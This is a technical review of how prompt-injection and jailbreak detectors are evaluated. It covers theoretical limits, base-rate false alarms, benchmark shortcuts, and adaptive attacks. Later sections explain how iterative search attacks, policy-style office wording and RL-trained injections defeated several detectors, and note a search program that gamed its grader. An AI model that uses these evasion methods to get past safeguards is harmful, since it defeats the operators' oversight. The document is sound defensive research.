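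The argument also extends to filters that rewrite prompts. This extension relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain set of edits, an attacker can use a similar method to hide a prompt that survives the same edits. No known watermark survives every edit, so the result doesn't show that all rewriting filters fail.

In one follow-up, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to measure the limit on real models. They gave simple filters increasing numbers of queries to choose or reject a model's answers. The rate of harmful outputs fell with more queries, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried. However, they identified harmful outputs by keywords, which can mistake a warning for instructions, so some of the remaining harm may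 be measurement error.

The theoretical argument is that safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. That is plausible, but an operator needs to know whether the remaining probability is closer to one answer in ten or one in a trillion.

### Undecidable policies

Other proofs establish limits that don't depend on the filter's speed. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and call it decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether an output is forbidden. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard without errors exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

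An error-free guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an error-free guard exists, someone can classify any text by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and then running the guard on the prompt and text, so the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a list and get an error-free guard.

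A guard can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do something harmful. Suppose a coding assistant writes a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and deletes the user's files if it finds one. To classify this program correctly, the guard would have to settle the conjecture. An algorithm that classified every program correctly could be used to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve.

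Several limits stop this result from condemning real detectors:

- Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. A complete table of correct verdicts exists in principle, although nobody could compile it.
- The theorem sets no minimum for the average error. For any distribution of outputs, Amer and colleagues show that some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes.
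- Their proof about harmful instructions assumes a recipient that carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say that an agent reading documents doesn't meet this description, so they haven't proved that prompt injection is undetectable.

A monitor can enforce a policy without errors if the policy is a list of forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. It only has to check the next action against the list, not predict what the program will do. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule against sending mail outside the company, provided that the assistant has no way to send mail that bypasses the monitor.

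Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, offer proofs that no perfect jailbreak classifier exists and that a weaker model can't consistently detect jailbreaks of a stronger one. They describe the paper as work in progress. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues for limits on AI security by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But most operators would be very happy with an imperfect detector that missed only one attack in a million.

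*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) proposes, and tests by experiment, the hypothesis that any attempt to reduce the remaining risk necessarily makes the application less useful or harder to use. This is usually true when an operator lowers the threshold of one detector, but not necessarily when the operator switches to a better detector. For example, the conversation detector that Hu and colleagues built had both a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate than the LLM judge they compared it with.

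### One sentence with two meanings

A simpler argument applies to detectors already in use. The sentence "Forward all messages about payments to this address" is a legitimate request when a clerk types it but may be an attack when it arrives in an email. A detector that receives only the sentence gives it the same score in both cases.

Suppose a text is malicious in a share p of its occurrences. If the detector flags the text, it is wrong in the harmless occurrences, a share of 1 − p. If it passes the text, it is wrong in the malicious ones, a share of p. Its error rate on that text is therefore at least

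min(p, 1 − p)

Flagging the text at random doesn't help. A detector that flags it with probability q has an expected error rate of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which lies between p and 1 − p, the error rates of never flagging it and always flagging it. This limit doesn't depend on assumptions about cryptography or computing power, so a larger model doesn't change it.

An invented example shows how much context can help. Suppose the forwarding sentence occurs 1,000 times in a year. Clerks type it 800 times, always legitimately. The other 200 occurrences are in emails, and 150 of those are attacks.

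| What the detector receives | Best rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | Always pass | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| The sentence and its source | Flag it in emails only | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The remaining 50 errors are genuine requests from colleagues or suppliers. The application could avoid some of these errors by also giving the detector the user's query. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a detector that receives the query and the retrieved document, scores the document's sentences, and removes those it classifies as malicious before the agent reads the rest.

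Some of the context a detector would need isn't in the application. For example, no detector can tell from an invoice whether a supplier has really changed its bank account, and the clerk may have to telephone to find out.

The formula counts both kinds of error equally, but an operator may not want to. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule that minimizes expected harm is to flag any text for which p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. That rule would block all 800 of the clerks' own requests if it were applied to the sentence alone.

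Attackers can also keep p small by copying wording that honest people use constantly, so the operator can't flag that wording without raising too many false alarms.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how three detectors score harmlessly worded instructions inserted into documents, where they count as injections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.070 for Protect AI's detector, 0.005 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.003 for the smaller one. Protect AI's detector scored the same instructions 0.523 when they appeared alone, so it rated them less suspicious when they were injections.

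Protect AI's detector scored an instruction 0.007 when it was surrounded by 600 characters of a coherent, harmless document and 0.600 when it was surrounded by 600 characters of neutral padding, so input length doesn't explain the difference. Missing context alone doesn't explain these errors either, because the detector received the document. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero in every setting, which fits its narrower task of finding explicit attack techniques.

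### When attacks are rare

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if nearly all traffic is harmless. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that logged a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the site's security officer to stop caring about the alarms.

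The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

P(attack | alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 90 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 90/999,900, or about 0.009%.

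| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps here, because even a detector that caught all 100 attacks at the 1% false-positive rate would be right in only 1% of its alarms.

The base rate differs between applications. On a public chatbot where one request in 100 is an attempted jailbreak, the same detector would raise 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. An internal document assistant might go months without an attack. Few operators know their base rate, because they can't count the attacks they miss.

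This also explains why a good test result can be misleading. In a test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs, the detector would raise 90 true alarms and one false alarm, for an F1 score of 0.94. With the same error rates, its F1 score would be 0.02 in the application, where 100 of a million requests are attacks.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited Axelsson's argument and found that the field still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. For prompt injection, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends evaluating detectors at low false-positive rates, because overall accuracy can hide how much legitimate work they block. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate and gives an example of a detector that misses almost every injection when its threshold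 is set to keep false alarms rare. A 1% rate is stricter than many tests use, but it still produces the 9,999 false alarms.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. Axelsson was concerned with a person who has to investigate them. If the application instead asks the user to rephrase, nobody reads the alarms, but it needlessly interrupts 1% of harmless requests. Suppose each attack the detector stops would have cost $1,000. The 90 true alarms save $90,000, so the detector pays for itself if a false alarm costs less than about $9. Rewording a question probably costs a user less than that, but half an hour of an analyst's time costs more.

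A second check can make human review practical. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 200 false ones remain, so 30% of the remaining alarms are real. This estimate is optimistic if the same harmless messages mislead both checks.

### Repeated attempts and long tasks

The rates so far describe one decision at a time, but an attacker can try again. If a detector catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 100 gets through is

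1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

After 459 attempts, it is just over 99%, though not every attempt that passes the detector will work on the model.

The 63% figure assumes that each of the 100 attempts has the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened to the others. If the attacker sends the same text 100 times to a detector that always gives it the same score, the other 99 attempts add nothing and the chance stays at 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%. The calculation is therefore a reference point, and the true probability could be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%.

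*BrowseSafe++* (2026) provides some evidence on how much misses overlap. It gave a detector the same web pages in three text formats. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS as the detector, the best single format caught 73.70% of attacks, and counting an alarm in any of the three formats raised this to 87.68%. Three independent checks that each caught 73.70% would together have caught about 98%. The other two formats caught fewer attacks, so the figure for independent checks should be somewhat lower, but attacks missed in one format were probably still more likely to be missed in another. Adding similar checks should therefore improve detection less than adding independent ones would.

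The operator can also limit the number of attempts. Someone who makes 100 attempts through one account sets off about 99 alarms. If the application closes the account after five attempts, the chance of getting at least one past the detector falls to about 5%. A limit works poorly against indirect injection, since the attacker can send emails from many addresses. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can try thousands of wordings privately and send only one that passes.

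False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose an agent reads 200 harmless passages during a task, the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.4% per passage, and any alarm interrupts the task. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks interrupted is

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

To interrupt only 1% of tasks, the false-positive rate per passage would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

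Passages from the same manual or website resemble each other, so false alarms are likely to come in clusters. Clustering doesn't change the average of 0.8 false alarms per task, but if every interrupted task contained at least four, at most 20% of tasks could be interrupted. The operator can also reduce the damage by dropping the flagged passage and letting the agent continue, although the answer may then lack something important.

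Checking passages separately also makes the base rate much lower. Suppose 100 of a million tasks contain an attack, each in a single passage. The detector then scores 200 million passages to find 100 malicious ones. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it raises 90 true alarms and about 800,000 false ones.

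## Tests on fixed collections of prompts

An operator needs to know a detector's error rates to estimate how many false alarms it will raise. Most published rates come from static tests, in which researchers run the detector on a fixed collection of prompts and compare its classifications with labels assigned by people. Static tests need few resources, anyone can repeat them, and researchers can use them to compare several detectors on the same inputs. But a detector can do well on one collection and fail on the next, sometimes because of how researchers assembled the first one.

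### How researchers build a test

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a test for detectors of indirect injection. Their harmless examples include the opening messages of chats and tasks from public training data that pair an instruction with a text, such as a passage to summarise. They made attacks by adding a second instruction to the text in one of these tasks. The simplest attacks put the new instruction at the end. Others add a command to ignore what came before, or a made-up answer to the original task so that the model treats it as finished. The researchers also included injections that people had written for HackAPrompt, a public competition.

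The labels depend on what the researchers want to detect. Jacob and colleagues label every chat message as harmless, because users are unlikely to inject instructions against themselves. Under that rule, flagging a jailbreak typed into a chatbot is a false alarm. Fomin labels jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests as malicious, so flagging them counts as correct in his test.

Instructions inside documents are also hard to label, because many are legitimate. The detector in *PIShield* (2025) treats instruction-like content in outside data as the sign of an injection, so it may flag legitimate instructions.

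Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on one part of their examples and tested it on another. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of harmless examples were flagged, because harmless traffic far outweighs attacks. Their detector caught 65.3% of the attacks, while Meta's first Prompt Guard, the best of the existing detectors they tried, caught 9.4%. The comparison favours their detector, which was trained on examples with the same sources and attack templates as the test examples. Prompt Guard's result is still poor, because the attacks were fairly simple.

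Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% takes a large test. A test with no false alarms only sets an upper limit on the rate, and researchers need nearly 3,000 harmless prompts to put that limit at 0.1% with 95% confidence.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

A detector that does well on test examples from the same sources as its training examples may do worse on text from other sources. Fomin, who works for the agent-security vendor Zenity, measured this difference. The July 2026 version of his study, which supersedes a February abstract, covers 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

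He trained and tested activation probes in two ways. In the usual method, cross-validation, he mixed all the datasets and divided the prompts into five parts, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. In the second method, he trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one, repeating this for each dataset. The second method is closer to what happens when an operator installs a finished detector in a new application. The table gives the AUC for probes on four models.

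| Model | Mixed datasets | Dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With an AUC of 0.996, a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random attack in about 0.4% of pairs. With an AUC of 0.912, this happens in 8.8% of pairs, 22 times as often. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the AUCs he gives for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17.

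Results on individual datasets varied much more. On InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool results, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of attacks without having trained on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Two features of the method may exaggerate the fall. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of one kind of attack, as happens with attempts to extract a password. The AUC also pools scores from separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. But Fomin also found that about a tenth of the prompts, all harmless, were exact duplicates across datasets. Some of the supposedly new prompts were therefore in the training data, which probably made the fall look smaller.

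### Detectors that learn the source

A detector can score well on mixed datasets by learning where each prompt came from. Fomin counts 17 datasets, treating two closely related ones as one. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. Based on the published counts, a detector that identified only each prompt's source and gave that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

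Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in one collection but has no reliable connection with attacks elsewhere. For example, one of the datasets consists of 10,000 harmless emails from the energy company Enron, so a detector trained on it may learn that office emails are safe and miss a hidden instruction in an emailed invoice.

The probe can also make the opposite error and flag harmless messages. In a separate test, the share of Enron emails it wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron emails were left out of its training data, perhaps because many of the remaining training emails contained injections. At that rate, a finance department's mail assistant would raise a false alarm on about one ordinary message in six.

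To test how easily a detector could learn to recognize a prompt's source, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. With the ordinary activations that the main probe uses, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It was right 96.6% of the time with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, each of which ideally represents one concept.

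The source is therefore easy to read from the activations, but a probe might still ignore it. Fomin looked for signs that probes use it by training them on the sparse features and comparing the weights. If a feature has weight w when the probe trains on everything, and weight w₋ᵢ when dataset i is missing, its retention is

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) had a retention below one half, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts. On Gemma, the share was 44%. The cut-off is a judgement call, and other reasonable choices give shares from 14% to 56% on Llama.

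These 14 features may not explain the fall in AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause it. When he deleted all 14, the average AUC on datasets with both labels changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

He also tried seven standard remedies, but none nearly closed the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training the detector so that a second network couldn't identify the source. The overall changes in held-out performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

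Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset gave the worst result. Detection rose by 21 points on a dataset of malicious emails but fell by 34 points on the injections in tool results. These directions seem to carry some information about attacks too, so removing them also removes that information. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings, and better tuning might help a little.

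### Comparing detectors on the same attacks

Fomin also tested Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama 3.1 8B as an LLM judge. Because these have different false-positive rates, he adjusted the probe's threshold to match each one. The table gives each competitor's detection rate, in per cent, beside the probe's at the same false-positive rate. He never trained the probe on the dataset used to test it.

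| Attacks | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe | LLM judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Injections in tool results | Not tested | 24.3 | Not tested | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |
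| **False-positive rate** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Llama Guard caught nearly all the plainly harmful requests, which it was built to find, but only about a quarter of the indirect injections. In the study's introduction, Fomin claims that probes catch more indirect attacks than all three competitors at matched false-positive rates. The results contradict this for Prompt Guard 2, which caught 37.3% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, while the probe caught 20.5% at the same rate. This exception matters because many operators need a false-positive rate at least that low.

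Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may be an artifact of the dataset. All 10,114 attempts use the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect a password whatever the user asks, and Fomin gave Prompt Guard 2 this prompt and the user's message as one text. A detector that always flagged the system prompt would score 100% regardless of the user's message. The dataset contains no harmless messages with that system prompt, so nobody can rule this out from the score.

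Two detectors built specifically for prompt injection made opposite mistakes. Protect AI's detector caught only 8% of indirect injections while flagging 4.2% of harmless prompts. A detector from the company Deepset caught more than 99.9% of the injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Fomin compared his four versions of the LLM judge's prompt on a smaller set of 10,054 texts:

| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections caught | False-positive rate |
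|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

With the security-analyst prompt, the judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which is higher than the prompt's average false-positive rate and means the judge hardly distinguished attacks from ordinary messages on email. A fifth prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but on attacks the judge ran out of space before it gave a verdict. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about larger judges.

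Some guard models are much less sensitive to wording than others. Young tested five guard models with seven prompt templates each. Accuracy varied across the templates by one percentage point for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and by nearly 21 for Google's ShieldGemma-2B.

### Known prompts and newly written ones

Developers may train a detector on the same published prompts that researchers later use to test it. Outsiders often can't check for this because the makers of most such detectors don't release their training data (Li and Liu, 2024, *InjecGuard*). To address this problem, Young (November 2025) wrote 145 new prompts, 135 of them harmful, and compared ten guard models on these and on 1,300 published ones.

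He reports detection rates, pooled across all ten models, of 54% to 91% for categories of known attacks and 3% to 50% for categories of new ones. He seems to have counted unreadable answers differently in the two ranges. The 54% matches the share of attacks in one category that the models didn't let through, including answers that the software couldn't interpret, while the 3% counts only correct verdicts. If only correct verdicts counted in both ranges, the lowest rate for a known category would be about 43%.

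Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell the most of any model, from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. But the published set includes 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, so a model that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the published set.

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% on the published prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but this is little evidence of a failure to generalise, because the model detected few attacks in either set. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the published attacks and 19% of the new ones, assuming it let through all ten of the new harmless prompts. Under the same assumption, Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of the published attacks and 29% of the new ones, so it did generalise poorly.

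The reason for that drop is less certain. Young suspects that the published prompts were in the model's training data but admits he can't prove it. He also wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to work, such as business requests, so they may be harder. To separate the two explanations, someone could test the model on new prompts written in the style of the published ones. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

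### Harmless prompts that contain trigger words

Some detectors raise false alarms because they have learned to associate particular words with attacks. Li and Liu built a collection called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and, separately, in harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise filtered the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining words, and the researchers checked them. The final set has 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three of these words.

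"Ignore" is a typical trigger word. Given a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, Protect AI's detector classified the question as an injection, with most of its attention on the word "ignore".

All the sentences in NotInject are harmless, so accuracy is the share that a detector lets through. The four open-source injection detectors in the test, including Protect AI's and the first Prompt Guard, all scored below 60%. Llama Guard 3 and Lakera Guard, a commercial product, scored far higher but were worse at catching attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%, so the score means little without the detection rate for attacks.

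As a remedy, Li and Liu trained a classifier and then tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token is not an attack, so any token the classifier flagged pointed to a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and added them to the training data. A detector trained on the expanded data averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra prompts from the same template that Li and Liu had used for NotInject, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the style of the test.

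Recent guard models raise far fewer false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite, the worst of those it compares, flagged two of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the first group and three of the last, and ShieldGemma flagged none. These low rates are not good evidence that injection detectors have stopped relying on trigger words, because these models mainly look for harmful content, and the two versions of ShieldGemma caught only 32% and 45% of harmful prompts in Young's test.

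### Choosing one threshold

An operator has to set a detector's threshold before knowing what the traffic will look like. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, from May 2026, reports tests of detectors trained on 694 prompts, using text from the same sources and from three unfamiliar settings. One detector uses only word frequencies, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fine-tuned text classifiers. LLM Guard, an existing toolkit, runs Protect AI's detector, which the researchers didn't retrain. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught when each detector flags 5% of harmless prompts.

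| Detector | Same sources | Harmful requests among ordinary tasks | Injections among NotInject sentences | A general injection dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62 | 28 | 54 | 15 |
| RoBERTa | 96 | 58 | 35 | 31 |
| DeBERTa | 94 | 52 | 60 | 29 |
| LLM Guard | 27 | 21 | 0.3 | 33 |

LLM Guard did best of the four on the general injection dataset but caught almost no attacks when the harmless prompts came from NotInject. Its detector gives many of those harmless prompts very high scores, so any threshold that lets 95% of them through also lets nearly every attack through. At a 1% false-positive rate on NotInject, it caught no attacks.

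The averages for the trained detectors come from three training runs, each on a different random sample of the same data. DeBERTa's 60% has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so retraining on a slightly different sample could produce a much better or much worse detector. This instability is unsurprising with only 694 training prompts, and a detector trained on tens of thousands might vary less.

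Even these figures overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers calculated the 5% point separately for each setting. In Fomin's tests, the threshold that gave the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Using a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset lowered the probe's F1 score by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, complain that evaluators often tune the threshold for each dataset without disclosing it in their published results. Both work for Constellation Network, the company whose detector they evaluate. They applied a single threshold to 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples, chosen for the highest F1 score with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. For comparisons with competitors, they instead set the threshold to match each competitor's published false-positive rate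 where one was available. They acknowledge that this second procedure uses the test data to set the threshold and slightly inflates their results.

A single threshold doesn't solve the other problems. The main result in *Gate AI* comes from randomly mixed datasets, although Goehausen and Sousa also leave out one dataset at a time as a check. The F1 score was about 0.986 in each of five rounds. A detector that flagged every sample would score 0.844, because about 73% of the samples are attacks.

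False-positive rates can also differ widely between kinds of text. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts overall, but 0.4% of one set of general instructions and 17.4% of the Enron emails. An operator protecting a mail assistant therefore needs the rate for email rather than the overall rate.

### What static tests leave out

A static test is more informative when the detector does badly. If the detector misses simple published attacks, an attacker needs little skill to get past it, but even if it catches them all, a new attack may still succeed. Testing on a dataset held out from training doesn't remove this limitation, as Fomin points out, because nobody wrote those prompts to defeat his probe. Nasr and colleagues argue for the same reason that static tests overstate how well defences resist attackers who adapt.

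The collections also lag behind the applications operators now run. The 500 jailbreaks that Young took from real users date from 2022 and 2023. Jacob and colleagues leave out multi-turn conversations and tool calls, and Young tests only single messages. Injections in tool results make up about 1% of Fomin's collection, so a detector could miss all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy.

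Public collections are also a poor substitute for an operator's own harmless traffic, but the operator can test a detector on that traffic directly. Suppose a company runs a detector on 100,000 old messages without blocking anything, and it flags 1,200. If nearly all the messages are harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 1.2%, and staff can read a sample of the flagged messages to see which kinds of text cause alarms. The company can't measure the detection rate this way, because the old messages probably contain few attacks and those attacks aren't labelled.

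## Laboratory tests in which the attacker adapts

In an adaptive test, the attacker sends a text, learns from the result, and revises the text to get past that particular defence. Several detectors that stopped nearly every attack in static tests, where the texts don't change, have failed adaptive ones. Some newer detectors have done well in adaptive tests, but mostly against weaker attackers.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the defence

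Security researchers hold that a detector should stop attackers even if they know how it works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for the same rule for military ciphers in 1883. Researchers apply it to detectors partly because secrets leak and partly because many detectors aren't secret. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or Protect AI's detector and practise against it, and customers of Google's cloud service can practise against Model Armor.

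Nasr and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. Leading conferences published defences against images with small, deliberate changes, and other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such images.

A program that used little computing power could usually break a defence for an image model, but programs are less effective against language models. GCG, a widely used method for optimising attack strings, makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens. Skilled people often do better by trial and error, but testing with them is expensive. Nasr and colleagues say that developers who test with more than fixed prompts therefore tend to run a standard program on a small budget, without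 adjusting it to the defence.

Studies also differ in what they let the attacker see. A numerical score is especially useful to the attacker. If a rewording lowers the detector's score from 0.98 to 0.91, the attacker knows that it helped, even though the detector flagged both versions.

| Access | What the attacker can use | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, internal activations and gradients | Models and detectors that anyone can download |
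| Black-box with scores | Any input, and the scores or probabilities it produces | A private copy of a detector, or a service that returns scores |
| Black-box, output only | Any input, and the final answer or decision | A public chatbot, or an agent that the attacker can also use |

An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may have even less information than the attacker in the last row, because they may never learn what the assistant did. But they can often build a similar assistant and practise on it first.

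### Twelve defences against attackers who learn

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in a study that circulated in October 2025 and is among the USENIX Security 2026 papers. Six are detectors. Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor classify text, while DataSentinel and MELON look for signs that outside text has changed what a model does. The other six defences change the prompt or retrain the model, and they did no better than the detectors. One model trained to resist injections had a reported attack success rate of 2% on fixed attacks and 96% in this study.

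The attacks all repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one worked, selects the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it using another language model to write the texts.

To attack the text classifiers and MELON, the researchers used a search program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new versions of the attack at a time. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The program also received the detector's confidence score and its decision on whether to raise an alarm. It could make up to 800 queries in each scenario.

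The 80 scenarios came from the AgentDojo test suite. Each one pairs a user's request, such as a question about a calendar event, with a task the attacker wants done, such as sending an email to a particular address. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The researchers checked the successes by hand because programs sometimes learn to exploit the scoring method. In another of their experiments, the attacking program earned high scores just by repeating a phrase many times.

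The figures in the table are percentages. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
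| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's detector and Model Armor as "above 90%", although two of the three were exactly 90%. The difference hardly matters, because in a test of 80 scenarios, 90% and 94% are only three scenarios apart.

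The results for the fixed attack were very different. PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely on Gemini, and a developer who ran only that test could have reported a perfect result. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a detector, so any detector would have appeared perfect.

Compared with no defence, Prompt Guard 2 lowered the search attack's success by six points on Gemini and did not lower it on GPT-5 Mini. The attack succeeded more often on GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI's detector than with no defence, but the increase is probably an artifact. The researchers excluded scenarios in which the detector deleted the secret that the attacker wanted, so the rate for that detector covers a slightly different set of scenarios. The search also varies a lot between runs.

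PIGuard lowered the attack's success by 29 points on Gemini and 26 on GPT-5 Mini, the largest reductions in the table. But with PIGuard, the agent on Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. This is surprising because PIGuard's developers designed it to avoid false alarms. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would be even this robust at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate.

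The texts that got through usually read like routine office instructions. They might describe a company policy requiring the assistant to log a request or notify someone before answering. Real company policies contain such instructions too, so a text classifier has little basis for flagging these texts.

Nasr and colleagues also say that stacking several detectors doesn't solve the problem. Their table pairs each detector with the model trained to resist injections, but not with another detector. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against that model alone, 95% with Prompt Guard 2 in front of it, and 64% with PIGuard in front of it.

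### Attacks on DataSentinel and MELON

DataSentinel raises an alarm when outside text stops a test model from repeating a secret code. The DataSentinel paper reported almost no missed attacks, including in tests with some adaptive attacks.

To test DataSentinel, Nasr and colleagues asked the main model either to judge whether a text was positive or negative or to decide whether it was spam. The attacker had to add text that made the model do the other job without setting off the alarm. They trained a language model to write this text using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacker received the methods section of the DataSentinel paper, and its reward depended partly on how likely the test model was to repeat the code. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example.

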